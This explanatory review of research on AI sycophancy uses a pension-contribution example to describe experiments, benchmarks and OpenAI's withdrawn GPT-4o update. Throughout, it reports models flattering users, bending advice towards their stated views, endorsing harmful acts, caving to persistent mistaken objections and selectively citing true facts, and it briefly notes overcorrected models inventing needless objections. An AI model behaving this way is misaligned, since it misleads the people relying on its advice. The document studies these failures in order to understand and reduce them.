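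A saver might ask a model to enrol her in her employer's pension plan. If the form arrives with a contribution rate of 3% already filled in, the model might leave it there and tell her that it has enrolled her at 3%. She could easily take that figure for the model's recommendation, although the form's designer chose it and the model simply did not change it.

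## Sycophancy: advice that bends towards the user

Suppose Anna and Ben have the same salary, savings, debts and retirement plans. Each asks a conversational model how much to pay into a pension. Anna says she is thinking of 4% of her salary, and Ben says he is thinking of 16%. The model would have recommended 10% to both if neither had expressed a view, but it recommends 7% to Anna and 13% to Ben.

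Either answer could pass for sound advice on its own, and the sycophancy is visible only when we compare them, because the two users differ in nothing but their initial leanings. A leaning can be relevant, though. Anna may favour 4% because she has an expensive loan or would rather spend the money now, and a good adviser would ask. A model that lowers its figure for one of those reasons is personalising its advice, whereas lowering it just because she mentioned 4% is sycophantic.

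| | What the model tells Anna | Sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | 10%, in courteous words | No |
| Empathy | 10%, with an acknowledgement that the cut in take-home pay will be hard | No |
| Personalisation | 5%, because she has a loan at 20% interest | No |
| Justified agreement | 10%, after she said she was thinking of 10% | No |
| Sycophancy | 7%, because she said she was thinking of 4% | Yes |

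*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means validating a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *The Price of Agreement* (2026), which covers financial uses of AI, defines it as a system's willingness to make mistakes it would not have made without information about the user. The second definition is easier to test, but it requires a known right answer.

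### Four forms of sycophancy

The simplest form of sycophancy is agreeing with a user's factual mistake. Anna says that her employer doesn't match contributions above 4%, and the model repeats this although the plan document it has just read gives the limit as 10%. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants. When a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also often repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem, even though they could name the poet when asked.

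A model can also endorse what a user has done or plans to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, point out that this may mean contradicting the user. If a user writes that she thinks she did something wrong and the model tells her she did the right thing, it disagrees with her claim but gives her the approval she hoped for. Tests that count only agreement with explicit statements miss such cases.

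Flattery is praise that the user or her work hasn't earned. A model can flatter without changing its recommendation, for example by calling Anna's 4% plan thoughtful and then recommending 10%. But flattery can distort an assessment. Sharma and colleagues found that the assistants they tested gave more positive feedback on arguments, poems and mathematical solutions when the user claimed to like or to have written them.

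The fourth form, giving way, happens only after the model has answered. For example, Anna objects to the 10% figure without giving a reason, and the model lowers it.

### How training can produce it

Developers commonly train conversational models on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same message and choose the one they prefer. A second model, called a preference model, learns to predict these choices. The developer then adjusts the conversational model to produce replies that the preference model scores more highly. If people choose agreeable replies even slightly more often, all else being equal, this training can make the conversational model agree with users more.

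Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, which develops Claude, used 15,000 comparisons to test whether people prefer replies that match the user's beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, and used the results to predict which reply people chose. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors. People also favoured truthful replies, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

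The researchers then tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It rated a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it rated the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. The researchers deliberately made that comparison demanding by selecting the most convincing of 4,096 sycophantic replies.

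Preference training was not the only cause of sycophancy. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning, the stage that uses the preference model. Some forms of sycophancy increased during that stage, but using the preference model to select replies reduced others.

Newer evidence narrows the explanation further. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, graded replies in three collections of human preferences and checked whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The figures below give the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one:

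| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 points | +14.2 points | +4.1 points |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 points | +23.4 points | −2.3 points |

Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where agreement was right. A model trained on those cases could still learn to agree in general, rather than only with valid claims. The researchers did not train models on these datasets, so they couldn't test this. The large difference between Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies, and Community Alignment, which sampled people from five countries, shows that the result depends on whom developers ask and how.

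Developers also use AI judges to score replies, and a well-meant instruction can lead a judge to reward sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a Claude model to write grading criteria for values such as supportiveness, without mentioning sycophancy. The criteria for supportiveness penalised replies that challenged the user's position. The criteria for social harmony rewarded replies that avoided contentious corrections, even when the user had the facts wrong.

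The researchers then trained copies of a small Llama model with criteria that promoted one of 20 such values or its opposite. Copies trained towards the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases on average, compared with 36.9% for copies trained towards the opposites. The rate was higher for all 20 values than for their opposites, but the researchers had picked values likely to cause trouble. Randomly chosen values sometimes raised the rate and sometimes lowered it.

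### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

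OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause the problem by weakening the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new training signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company had blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, and neither includes an experiment that isolates the effect of any one change.

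Automated tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. Users may give a reply a thumbs-up because it repeats their own mistakes.

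OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user tests look good.

### How common it is in newer models

Estimates vary widely with the test and the model. Cheng and colleagues found that, in reply to general requests for advice, 11 models endorsed users' actions 47% more than human advisers did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human figure is zero only because the researchers chose the posts this way, and a friend reading them would presumably side with some of the posters too.

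Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, came closer to the comparison between Anna and Ben. They asked 1,500 people which way they were leaning in decisions such as how to invest money, then let them discuss some of the decisions with a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. In total, it gave 63% more arguments for the leaning than against it. The researchers also sent standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. Their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average model, and they found no clear trend over time. Since this test used only first replies, it doesn't show whether newer models are less likely to give in when users object.

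Giving a model background on its user can also make it more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 messages, each written as if from a particular fictional user and designed to elicit agreement. Without background on the user, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate by an average of 7 percentage points. The rate rose for every model, by 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 points for GPT-4o Mini.

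Giving the models a different user's profile made little difference, so the mere presence of a profile did not cause the increase. The average increase was almost the same for high and medium stakes. Even without profiles, the models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed unreceptive to disagreement, compared with 14.0% when she seemed open to it. The models may therefore be least likely to correct users who resist correction.

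*The Price of Agreement* reports a similar pattern in financial tasks. Performance fell by a low to modest amount when users objected, but substantially when background information about the user conflicted with the right answer.

### A numerical model of bent advice

A simple model shows how bent advice affects a final choice. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *s* be the degree of sycophancy, from 0 for none to 1 for complete agreement:

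spoken advice = (1 − *s*) × independent advice + *s* × user's first view

Anna's first view is 4%, and the independent advice is 10%. If *s* is 0.5, the model recommends 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 4% = 7%. If she moves halfway towards that figure, she ends at 5.5%. Her weight of advice is then 0.5 on the advice she hears, but 0.25 on the independent advice. In general, a weight of *w* on the advice she hears corresponds to a weight of *w*(1 − *s*) on the independent advice.

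Ben's choice changes in the same way from the other side:

| | Anna | Ben | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 4% | 16% | 12 points |
| After independent advice (*s* = 0) | 7% | 13% | 6 points |
| After bent advice (*s* = 0.5) | 5.5% | 14.5% | 9 points |
| After complete agreement (*s* = 1) | 4% | 16% | 12 points |

Sycophancy weakens the correction here, but it does not make either user more extreme. At worst, it leaves them where they started. If Anna came back several times and the model bent its advice towards her latest view each time, she would go from 4% to 5.5%, 6.6% and 7.5%, slowly approaching 10%. To push her below 4%, the model would have to recommend less than she had proposed.

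The calculation also gives the best argument for bending a little. If Anna would give a blunt 10% a weight of only 0.2, she would end at 5.2%, slightly below the 5.5% she reaches after hearing 7%. But hearing 7% would mislead her into believing that the adviser considers 7% enough. The model could avoid this by recommending 10% and suggesting 7% as a first step.

The model leaves out confidence. In experiments by Schultze and colleagues, people became more confident when advice was close to their own estimate, so Anna might become more confident in a figure near 4% even as she moves slightly away from it.

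### How agreement can amplify a belief

For agreement to make someone more extreme, it has to count as new evidence. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulate how this could happen. Their simulated user is undecided between a true claim and a false one, and updates her belief by the rules of probability. Each round of conversation has four steps:

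1. She states an opinion, choosing each side with the probability she currently gives it.
2. The chatbot receives two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of favouring the truth.
3. It reports one piece. An impartial reply picks at random, while a sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and may invent it.
4. She updates her belief as if the chatbot had picked at random.

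Each reported piece multiplies the odds of the side it favours by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. Starting from even odds, she becomes at least 99% sure of the false claim once she has heard 12 more pieces for it than against it. No single piece is persuasive, but she goes wrong by adding them up as though her opinion had not influenced which ones she heard.

The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of up to 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. The user very rarely reached 99% confidence in the false claim when the chatbot was impartial, but did so half the time when it was always sycophantic. Even one sycophantic reply in ten raised the rate significantly.

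Restricting the chatbot to true statements helped but did not solve the problem. If the user voices the false claim, a chatbot that picks whichever of two true pieces of evidence agrees with the user can support the claim 1 − 0.6² = 64% of the time. An impartial choice would support it only 40% of the time. If Anna suspects that pensions are a waste of money, for example, a chatbot could truthfully tell her about a bad year for shares, a rise in fees and a fund that closed, and leave out the decades of growth.

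Warning the user also helped only partly. Chandra and colleagues simulated a user who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to work out how often it was. She was much less likely than an unwarned user to become sure of the false claim, but when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic, her risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the sycophancy became easier to notice and the risk declined. A chatbot that selected true facts was more dangerous to her than one that also invented facts, probably because selection is harder to detect.

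So amplification happens only when the user's opinion influences the evidence she gets in conversation, she doesn't discount that evidence enough, and this repeats many times. Bending a single recommendation from 10% to 7% doesn't meet these conditions, but a month of daily conversations about whether pensions are a fraud might.

The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs. The simulated user learns about the question only from the chatbot, whereas Anna could ask a colleague or read her pension statement. Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 reported cases in which people became convinced of outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. Such reports can't show how many of these people would have developed the beliefs anyway.

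### Giving way after an objection

When Anna objects to a recommendation, she becomes the adviser, and the model can accept or reject her objection. It can therefore over-rely on a mistaken objection or under-rely on a sound one.

If a user overrides a recommendation and the model maintains it, she at least knows that they disagree. If the model instead agrees with her, her objection goes untested, and she may take the agreement as confirmation. Suppose she thinks her objection has a 50% chance of being right, and expects the model to agree with 80% of sound objections and 20% of unsound ones. Its agreement should then raise her confidence to 80%. If it actually agrees with 95% of sound objections and 90% of unsound ones, its agreement justifies only 51% confidence.

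Early assistants backed down easily when users doubted their answers. When Sharma and colleagues expressed doubt about an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Other assistants also changed right answers to wrong ones, even after stating high confidence.

Current models can still give way if the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who is always wrong, never concedes and finds a new argument each time. Each conversation started from one of 100 questions containing a false assumption or 100 requests for advice based on a stereotype, and continued for up to 25 replies from the tested model. They counted a model as giving way only if it asserted the false claim or stereotype as a general truth.

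| | False assumption, within 5 replies | False assumption, within 25 replies | Stereotype, within 5 replies | Stereotype, within 25 replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false assumptions include the 2–8% of cases in which a model failed to give the right answer at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user and judged the replies, which may have biased its own result. A person who checked 100 judgements agreed with 88 of them. Few real users would argue for 25 rounds about test topics such as how traffic lights detect cars, so the figures for later rounds measure how models behave under unusual pressure.

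Models weakened their position after 44% of emotional appeals, compared with 20% of appeals to logic and 22% of plain disagreements. The simulated user chose its own tactics, so emotional appeals may have come when the model was already wavering. In at least half of the collapses the researchers could analyse, the model's written reasoning still contained the right answer, so ignorance alone doesn't explain these failures. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a planned correction, but the reply left the correction out.

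Tang and colleagues tested only mistaken users, so a model that never changed its mind would have earned a perfect score. But sometimes the user is right. In an invented example, users object to 100 answers. The model was wrong in 30 of these cases and right in 70:

| | Accepts sound objections | Accepts mistaken objections | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 30 of 30 | 70 of 70 | 30 |
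| Never gives way | 0 of 30 | 0 of 70 | 70 |
| Weighs the objection | 24 of 30 | 14 of 70 | 80 |

A test with only mistaken objections would rank the stubborn model first, even though the model that weighs objections gives more correct answers. A separate experiment by Sharma and colleagues was fairer in one respect, because users sometimes suggested the right answer and sometimes a wrong one, always expressing the same uncertainty. An assistant that follows right and wrong suggestions equally often is deferring to the user's opinion, while one that follows mainly the right ones is using that opinion as a reason to check its answer.

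### Reducing sycophancy without needless disagreement

Developers can intervene during training. *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) lists three early methods that reduced sycophancy: further training on artificial examples, retraining only the relevant parts of a model, and adjusting its internal activity as it produces a reply. Sharma and colleagues left the conversational model unchanged and instead placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the preference model scored. With this request, the preference model chose truthful replies more often. Without it, the preference model chose a sycophantic reply about 75% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. A perfect judge would have done so about 25% of the time, because in those cases there was no truthful reply to choose.

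Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking whether preference data reward agreement with invalid claims and reweighting the data if they do, but they have not yet trained a model this way. They also suggest withholding or rewriting user profiles when a task calls for correction. In their experiment, placing a long, unrelated technical conversation between the profile and the question reduced the profile's effect from 7.0 to 3.9 percentage points. But withholding Anna's profile would also prevent the model from taking her loan into account. A developer could try keeping facts such as the loan in the profile and leaving out her opinions about pensions.

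Anna can reduce the problem by describing her finances and asking for a figure before she mentions 4%. She can also start a new conversation and say she favours 16%. If the answers differ and her finances don't explain why, the difference shows how far the model shifts its advice towards the user's stated view. This works less well if the model has access to her earlier conversations.

Any of these methods can overcorrect. In the numerical model, a negative *s* means the adviser exaggerates its disagreement. Anna and Ben should both save 10%, but at *s* = −0.5 the adviser would recommend 13% to Anna and 7% to Ben. An AI model might also invent objections to a sensible plan because its training penalised agreement.

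Bhattacharjee and colleagues call this error inappropriate pushback. But their 3,298 test messages contain only claims that are invalid, contested or impossible to verify, so a model that challenged every claim would do very well. To detect needless disagreement, a test of pension advice would need a third user, besides Anna and Ben, who already favours 10%. The model should simply tell her that she is right.

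## What sycophantic advice does to decisions

The usual worry about sycophancy is that consulting a conversational model moves users further in the direction they were already leaning, because its advice favours what they are inclined to do and they give weight to that advice. On this view, Anna, who was thinking of paying 4% into her pension, would end up paying even less.

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. In the numerical model, sycophantic advice moved Anna from 4% to 5.5%, away from her leaning, though less far than independent advice would have moved her. To test whether real people instead move toward their leaning, an experiment needs a group that gets no advice.

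### How often models take the user's side

In a study published in *Science* in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 3,027 requests for personal advice and compared the replies with human ones. People endorsed what the user had done or wanted to do in 39% of their replies, and the researchers report that the models' rate was 48% higher. This appears to mean 48 percentage points, because they label each model with its difference from the human rate, so the models' average would be about 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly endorsed or rejected the action, about 885 of the 3,027 for a typical model.

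The models also endorsed 47% of harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work, again counting only replies that took a side. The article's headline figure is that models affirmed users 49% more often than humans did. This matches the average of the 48%, the 47% and a third figure, 51%, from Reddit posts about who was in the wrong. Only the 48% comes from an open comparison with human replies, because the human figure for the Reddit posts was zero by design and the article gives none for the harmful acts.

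The human replies came from top-voted Reddit comments and professional advice columnists, according to an earlier draft by Cheng and colleagues. Maier and colleagues object that most came from Reddit, where people expect each other to argue. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that Reddit has its own norms, but report that their result for the posts about wrongdoing held up when they used other baselines, including the judgements of online workers.

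The donation experiment by Maier and colleagues is a fairer comparison because its human advisers chatted live. The model still affirmed users' plans nearly twice as often as they did. So the objection casts doubt on the size of the gap, but not on its existence. Even the human advisers openly challenged the user in only 3% of chats.

### Advice about personal conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test how such approval affects them. In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes, adapted from Reddit posts where other users had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had sided with her. Participants read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their actions in the dispute, then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising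 or changing their behaviour.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had set the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of the user's actions. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table gives the difference between people who met approval and people who met disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale:

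| | Imagined dispute, tone of reply varied | Imagined dispute, stated source varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.04 (62% higher) | +1.53 (43% higher) | +1.04 (25% higher) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 (28% lower) | −1.03 (21% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

Both effects were smallest when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew much more about the dispute than a short description could tell them. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. Approving replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

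A warm, humanlike tone in the reply made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. People trusted the reply less when they thought an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Labeling advice as AI-generated may therefore lower people's opinion of the adviser without protecting them from its influence.

None of the experiments had a group that received neutral advice or no advice, so they can't separate the effect of approval from that of criticism. Suppose someone with no adviser would rate herself 5 out of 7 for being in the right. A one-point gap between the approval and criticism groups could mean that approval raised her rating to 6 and criticism had no effect, or that criticism lowered it to 4 and approval had no effect. Even neutral advice may not be a reliable baseline, because Cheng and colleagues found that people often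 read supposedly neutral replies as approval.

In the imagined disputes, the Reddit community's verdict at least supported the critical reply. In the live chats, the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and nobody knew who was at fault. Some of the people who felt less inclined to apologise may not have been in the wrong.

### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann did include a group without advice. Each of their 1,500 American participants made ten decisions from a set of 30. They might divide money between themselves and a stranger, invest in a fund for a year, estimate a tax bill or choose how many tedious counting jobs to do for pay. Most of the decisions involved real money.

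Participants read about a decision and chose which of two directions they were leaning in. For that decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to make their final choice immediately, to chat first with an ordinary chatbot meant to resemble ChatGPT, or to chat first with one that had an extra instruction to make them feel confident in their leaning. Chats lasted between two and a half and four minutes. The suggested opening message, which participants could edit, stated which way they were leaning.

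To measure polarisation, Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who leaned towards a higher number with people who leaned towards a lower one:

polarisation = average choice of those leaning up − average choice of those leaning down

They expressed the result in standard deviations of the choices people made without a chat. If agreeable advice pushes people further in the direction they favour, the gap should grow.

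| | No chat | Ordinary chatbot | Extra-sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's arguments that supported the user's leaning | | 62% | 77% |
| How much likelier it was to raise an argument that supported the leaning | | 29 points | 59 points |
| Gap between the two groups' choices | 1.03 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Change compared with no chat | | −0.22 | −0.03 |

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, yet it narrowed the gap between the two groups' answers by about a fifth. People who leaned up chose lower numbers than they would have without it, and people who leaned down chose higher ones. The estimated effect was in this direction in 25 of the 30 decisions. The only sign that chats pushed answers further apart was a borderline result for how much people would pay for two bags of coffee, which could easily be chance among 30 decisions.

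Extra sycophancy removed most of the narrowing but did not detectably polarise choices compared with no chat. This is close to the numerical model, where complete agreement leaves Anna and Ben where they began.

Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers in fields including economics, psychology and computer science. 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would drive people's choices apart. In fact, the chatbot brought choices together, although sycophancy in itself pushed them apart. Only six researchers predicted both effects. Most of the others who expected choices to come together thought that sycophancy would backfire, with people moving away from their leaning because the chatbot was so obviously agreeing with them.

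The comparison with these forecasts uses a smaller estimate of the narrowing, 0.13 standard deviations, which treats three of the 30 decisions differently. Those three were yes-or-no choices. A person who leans towards yes and would have chosen it anyway can't move further in that direction, so anything that makes her choice less predictable will narrow the gap. For these decisions, the smaller estimate uses people's certainty that one option was right instead of their choice. It is probably the safer figure, and it still has the opposite sign to what most of the experts predicted.

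### How agreeable advice can bring choices together

Most of an adviser's arguments can support someone's leaning even when the new ones count against it. Suppose Anna has three reasons for saving only 4%: her rent is high, she wants to travel and she may change jobs. The model repeats all three approvingly, then mentions that her employer matches contributions up to 10% and that she would get tax relief on her own. Three of its five arguments (60%) support her leaning, close to the 62% in the experiment. But she had already thought of those three, and both of the new ones favour saving more.

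Several findings fit this explanation. In tasks with a right answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations, so its information was useful. Across tasks, the chatbot narrowed the gap between people's choices less when a larger share of its arguments supported the user's leaning. That share predicted the effect better than flattery did, so the content of the advice probably mattered more than its tone. If sycophancy had backfired, the more sycophantic chatbot would have narrowed the gap more, but it did the reverse. The narrowing was also no greater in tasks where people deliberated longer, so extra time to think doesn't seem to explain it.

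Participants became more certain of their choices after talking to either chatbot. The extra-sycophantic one raised their certainty more than the ordinary one did. It also seemed to help their accuracy less, though that difference was not significant in every analysis. People who judged the two chatbots by how sure they felt afterwards would probably prefer the one that seemed to help them less.

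The narrowing may not be an improvement for every kind of decision. Smaller errors are better when people estimate a tax bill, but there is no correct amount to give a stranger, and a generous person who gives less after a chat has not obviously made a better decision. People did report more certainty that such choices were right for them, but that is weak evidence of better decisions, since even a flattering chatbot can make people more certain.

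### Why the experiments seem to disagree

The two main experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Cheng and colleagues | Conlon and Schwardmann |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Advice that disapproved | No advice |
| Outcome | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends | Choices, mostly for real money |
| Task | A dispute with another person | 30 decisions from economics and related fields |
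| Personal stake | The user's own conduct | Usually a few dollars |
| Result | People felt more in the right and less willing to make amends | Choices moved away from the initial leaning |

The choice of comparison group alone could explain much of the disagreement. Anna's 5.5% is lower than the 7% she would choose after independent advice, and higher than the 4% she would choose alone. Experiments like the one by Cheng and colleagues measure something like the first difference, and experiments like Conlon and Schwardmann's measure the second. Sycophantic advice can therefore be worse than candid advice and still leave people better off than no advice.

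*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one. The neutral chatbot had no instructions about whether to agree with the user, and a second processing step removed any approving language left in its replies. In an additional study with 1,099 people who had one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these are similar enough to suggest that some of the earlier effect came from the disapproving chatbot.

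People who feel more in the right may not act differently, and they can tell a researcher they are unwilling to apologise without consequence. But many decisions about relationships consist largely of such attitudes, and the difference in the letters suggests that these attitudes can affect what people write to each other.

The kind of task probably matters as well. A chatbot can explain how a tax schedule works or point out a risk that the user overlooked. In a dispute between friends, it has only one friend's account and can't supply the facts she left out, so agreeing with her may add approval without adding much information. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions concerned matters such as dividing money or supporting a policy, and none required participants to admit that they had treated somebody badly. The researchers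 suggest that sycophancy may have stronger effects where a person's identity or self-image is involved.

Political opinions are one such case. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied attitudes to four highly polarised issues. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on these attitudes, while models explicitly set to be sycophantic or to oppose the user sometimes shifted them. The title therefore describes what a deliberately sycophantic model can do. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2026), Sun and Wang found that attitudes to self-driving vehicles were largely unchanged after a conversation with a model.

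Ibrahim and colleagues looked at overconfidence and found that three weeks with a sycophantic chatbot did not lead people to rate themselves more highly against the average person. They tended to rate themselves more highly against the people in their own lives, but chance could explain that difference.

An experiment that gave people with real conflicts an approving adviser, a disapproving adviser or no adviser would provide stronger evidence than any of these comparisons. Researchers could also follow up to see who actually apologised.

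### When the user starts with a mistake

The risk should be greatest when a user's leaning is wrong and she can't easily tell. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) studied this with 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs that trained a model to make predictions, and the researchers had planted four errors in each. For one program, the student could consult a chatbot that endorsed mistaken ideas about what was wrong, and for the other, a chatbot that tended to correct those ideas.

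| | Sycophantic chatbot | Corrective chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the possible improvement achieved | 5% | 49% |
| Share of the work spent over-relying on unhelpful advice | 47% | 3% |

With the sycophantic chatbot, the improvement was indistinguishable from zero. Students brought similar numbers of mistaken ideas to both chatbots and relied on both about equally often, so the difference came from how the chatbots responded to those mistakes. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot about a problem that the program didn't have and received irrelevant code. The student took this as a sign of being on the right track, then spent several rounds trying to make the code run.

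This is much stronger evidence of worse decisions than a rise in confidence would be, but it comes from a small group at one university and a task designed to bring out the problem. Before using each chatbot, students wrote down their theories about the errors, and the researchers encouraged them to start from these instead of asking open questions. A separate model that had seen the solutions also flagged the students' misconceptions for the chatbot. An ordinary candid model wouldn't have that help, so its advantage over a sycophantic one might be smaller. The experiment also had no unaided group, so it's unclear whether students with the sycophantic chatbot did worse than they would have alone.

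Agreement can mislead people even when everything the adviser says is true. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a version of psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. An AI agent running on GPT-5.1 supplied more examples. If a participant guessed that the numbers went up by two, one version of the agent gave examples that fitted the guess, such as 8-10-12, while another gave examples that fitted the real rule but contradicted the guess, such as 2-8-14. Other participants saw random sequences of even numbers or interacted with the model behaving as it ordinarily does.

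Some arithmetic shows why the agreeable examples are misleading. Suppose the numbers run from 1 to 20 and she is undecided between two rules. "Even numbers that go up by two" allows 8 sequences, and "any three even numbers" allows 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000. If the agent picks at random from the sequences that the real rule allows, the chance of seeing 8-10-12 is 1 in 8 under the narrow rule and 1 in 1,000 under the broad one. Seeing it should then multiply the odds in favor of the narrow rule over the broad one by 125.

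But if the agent picks only sequences that fit her guess, the chance is 1 in 8 under either rule, and she learns nothing from the example. If she treats the chosen example as a random one, she makes the same mistake as the simulated user in Chandra and colleagues' model. Conlon and Schwardmann cite Batista and Griffiths's research as evidence that using AI may strengthen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes.

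The puzzle also helps explain why their own experiment came out differently. The agreeable agent in the puzzle never produces a counterexample, whereas 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments in the experiment still supported the other side.

### Whether people notice

People could protect themselves by discounting agreement, but only if they notice it. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, 17 of the 24 students did not. Twelve saw no difference between the two chatbots, and five attributed the difference to something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation. On average, the students rated the chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. Some blamed themselves for asking the sycophantic one poor questions.

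By contrast, *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports that people rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations higher in sycophancy than less sycophantic ones. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of a highly sycophantic chatbot would be higher than a random rating of a less sycophantic one about 95% of the time.

These results are compatible. The scale asked people directly about traits such as uncritical agreement and excessive flattery, in conversations about personal and moral matters. The students were focused on a technical problem, and Bo and colleagues had varied only whether the chatbot endorsed mistakes. Users can recognise that kind of sycophancy only if they know their idea was wrong, and novices usually don't. Experience with chatbots may help a little. Sycophancy did less harm to the beliefs of students who used chatbots often, and in Conlon and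 Schwardmann's experiment, frequent users moved further from their initial leanings than other participants.

### Whether people prefer sycophantic advice

If users like sycophancy, companies have a commercial reason to supply it. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated approving replies 9–15% higher in quality than disapproving ones. In the live chats and one of the imagined disputes, they also reported trusting the adviser 6–9% more and were 13% more inclined to consult it again.

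Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled chatbots on a personal problem, then asked which they would most like to continue talking to. Of the participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. They tended to say that it understood them best, and were more likely than people who chose the challenging one to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than others to say that their choice gave the most useful advice.

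In an older experiment, by contrast, people relied less on a sycophantic model. In 2024, Carro gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version set to agree with whatever answer they proposed. Everyone had to use the model for the first question, but could choose whether to use it for the other two. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its answers throughout, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

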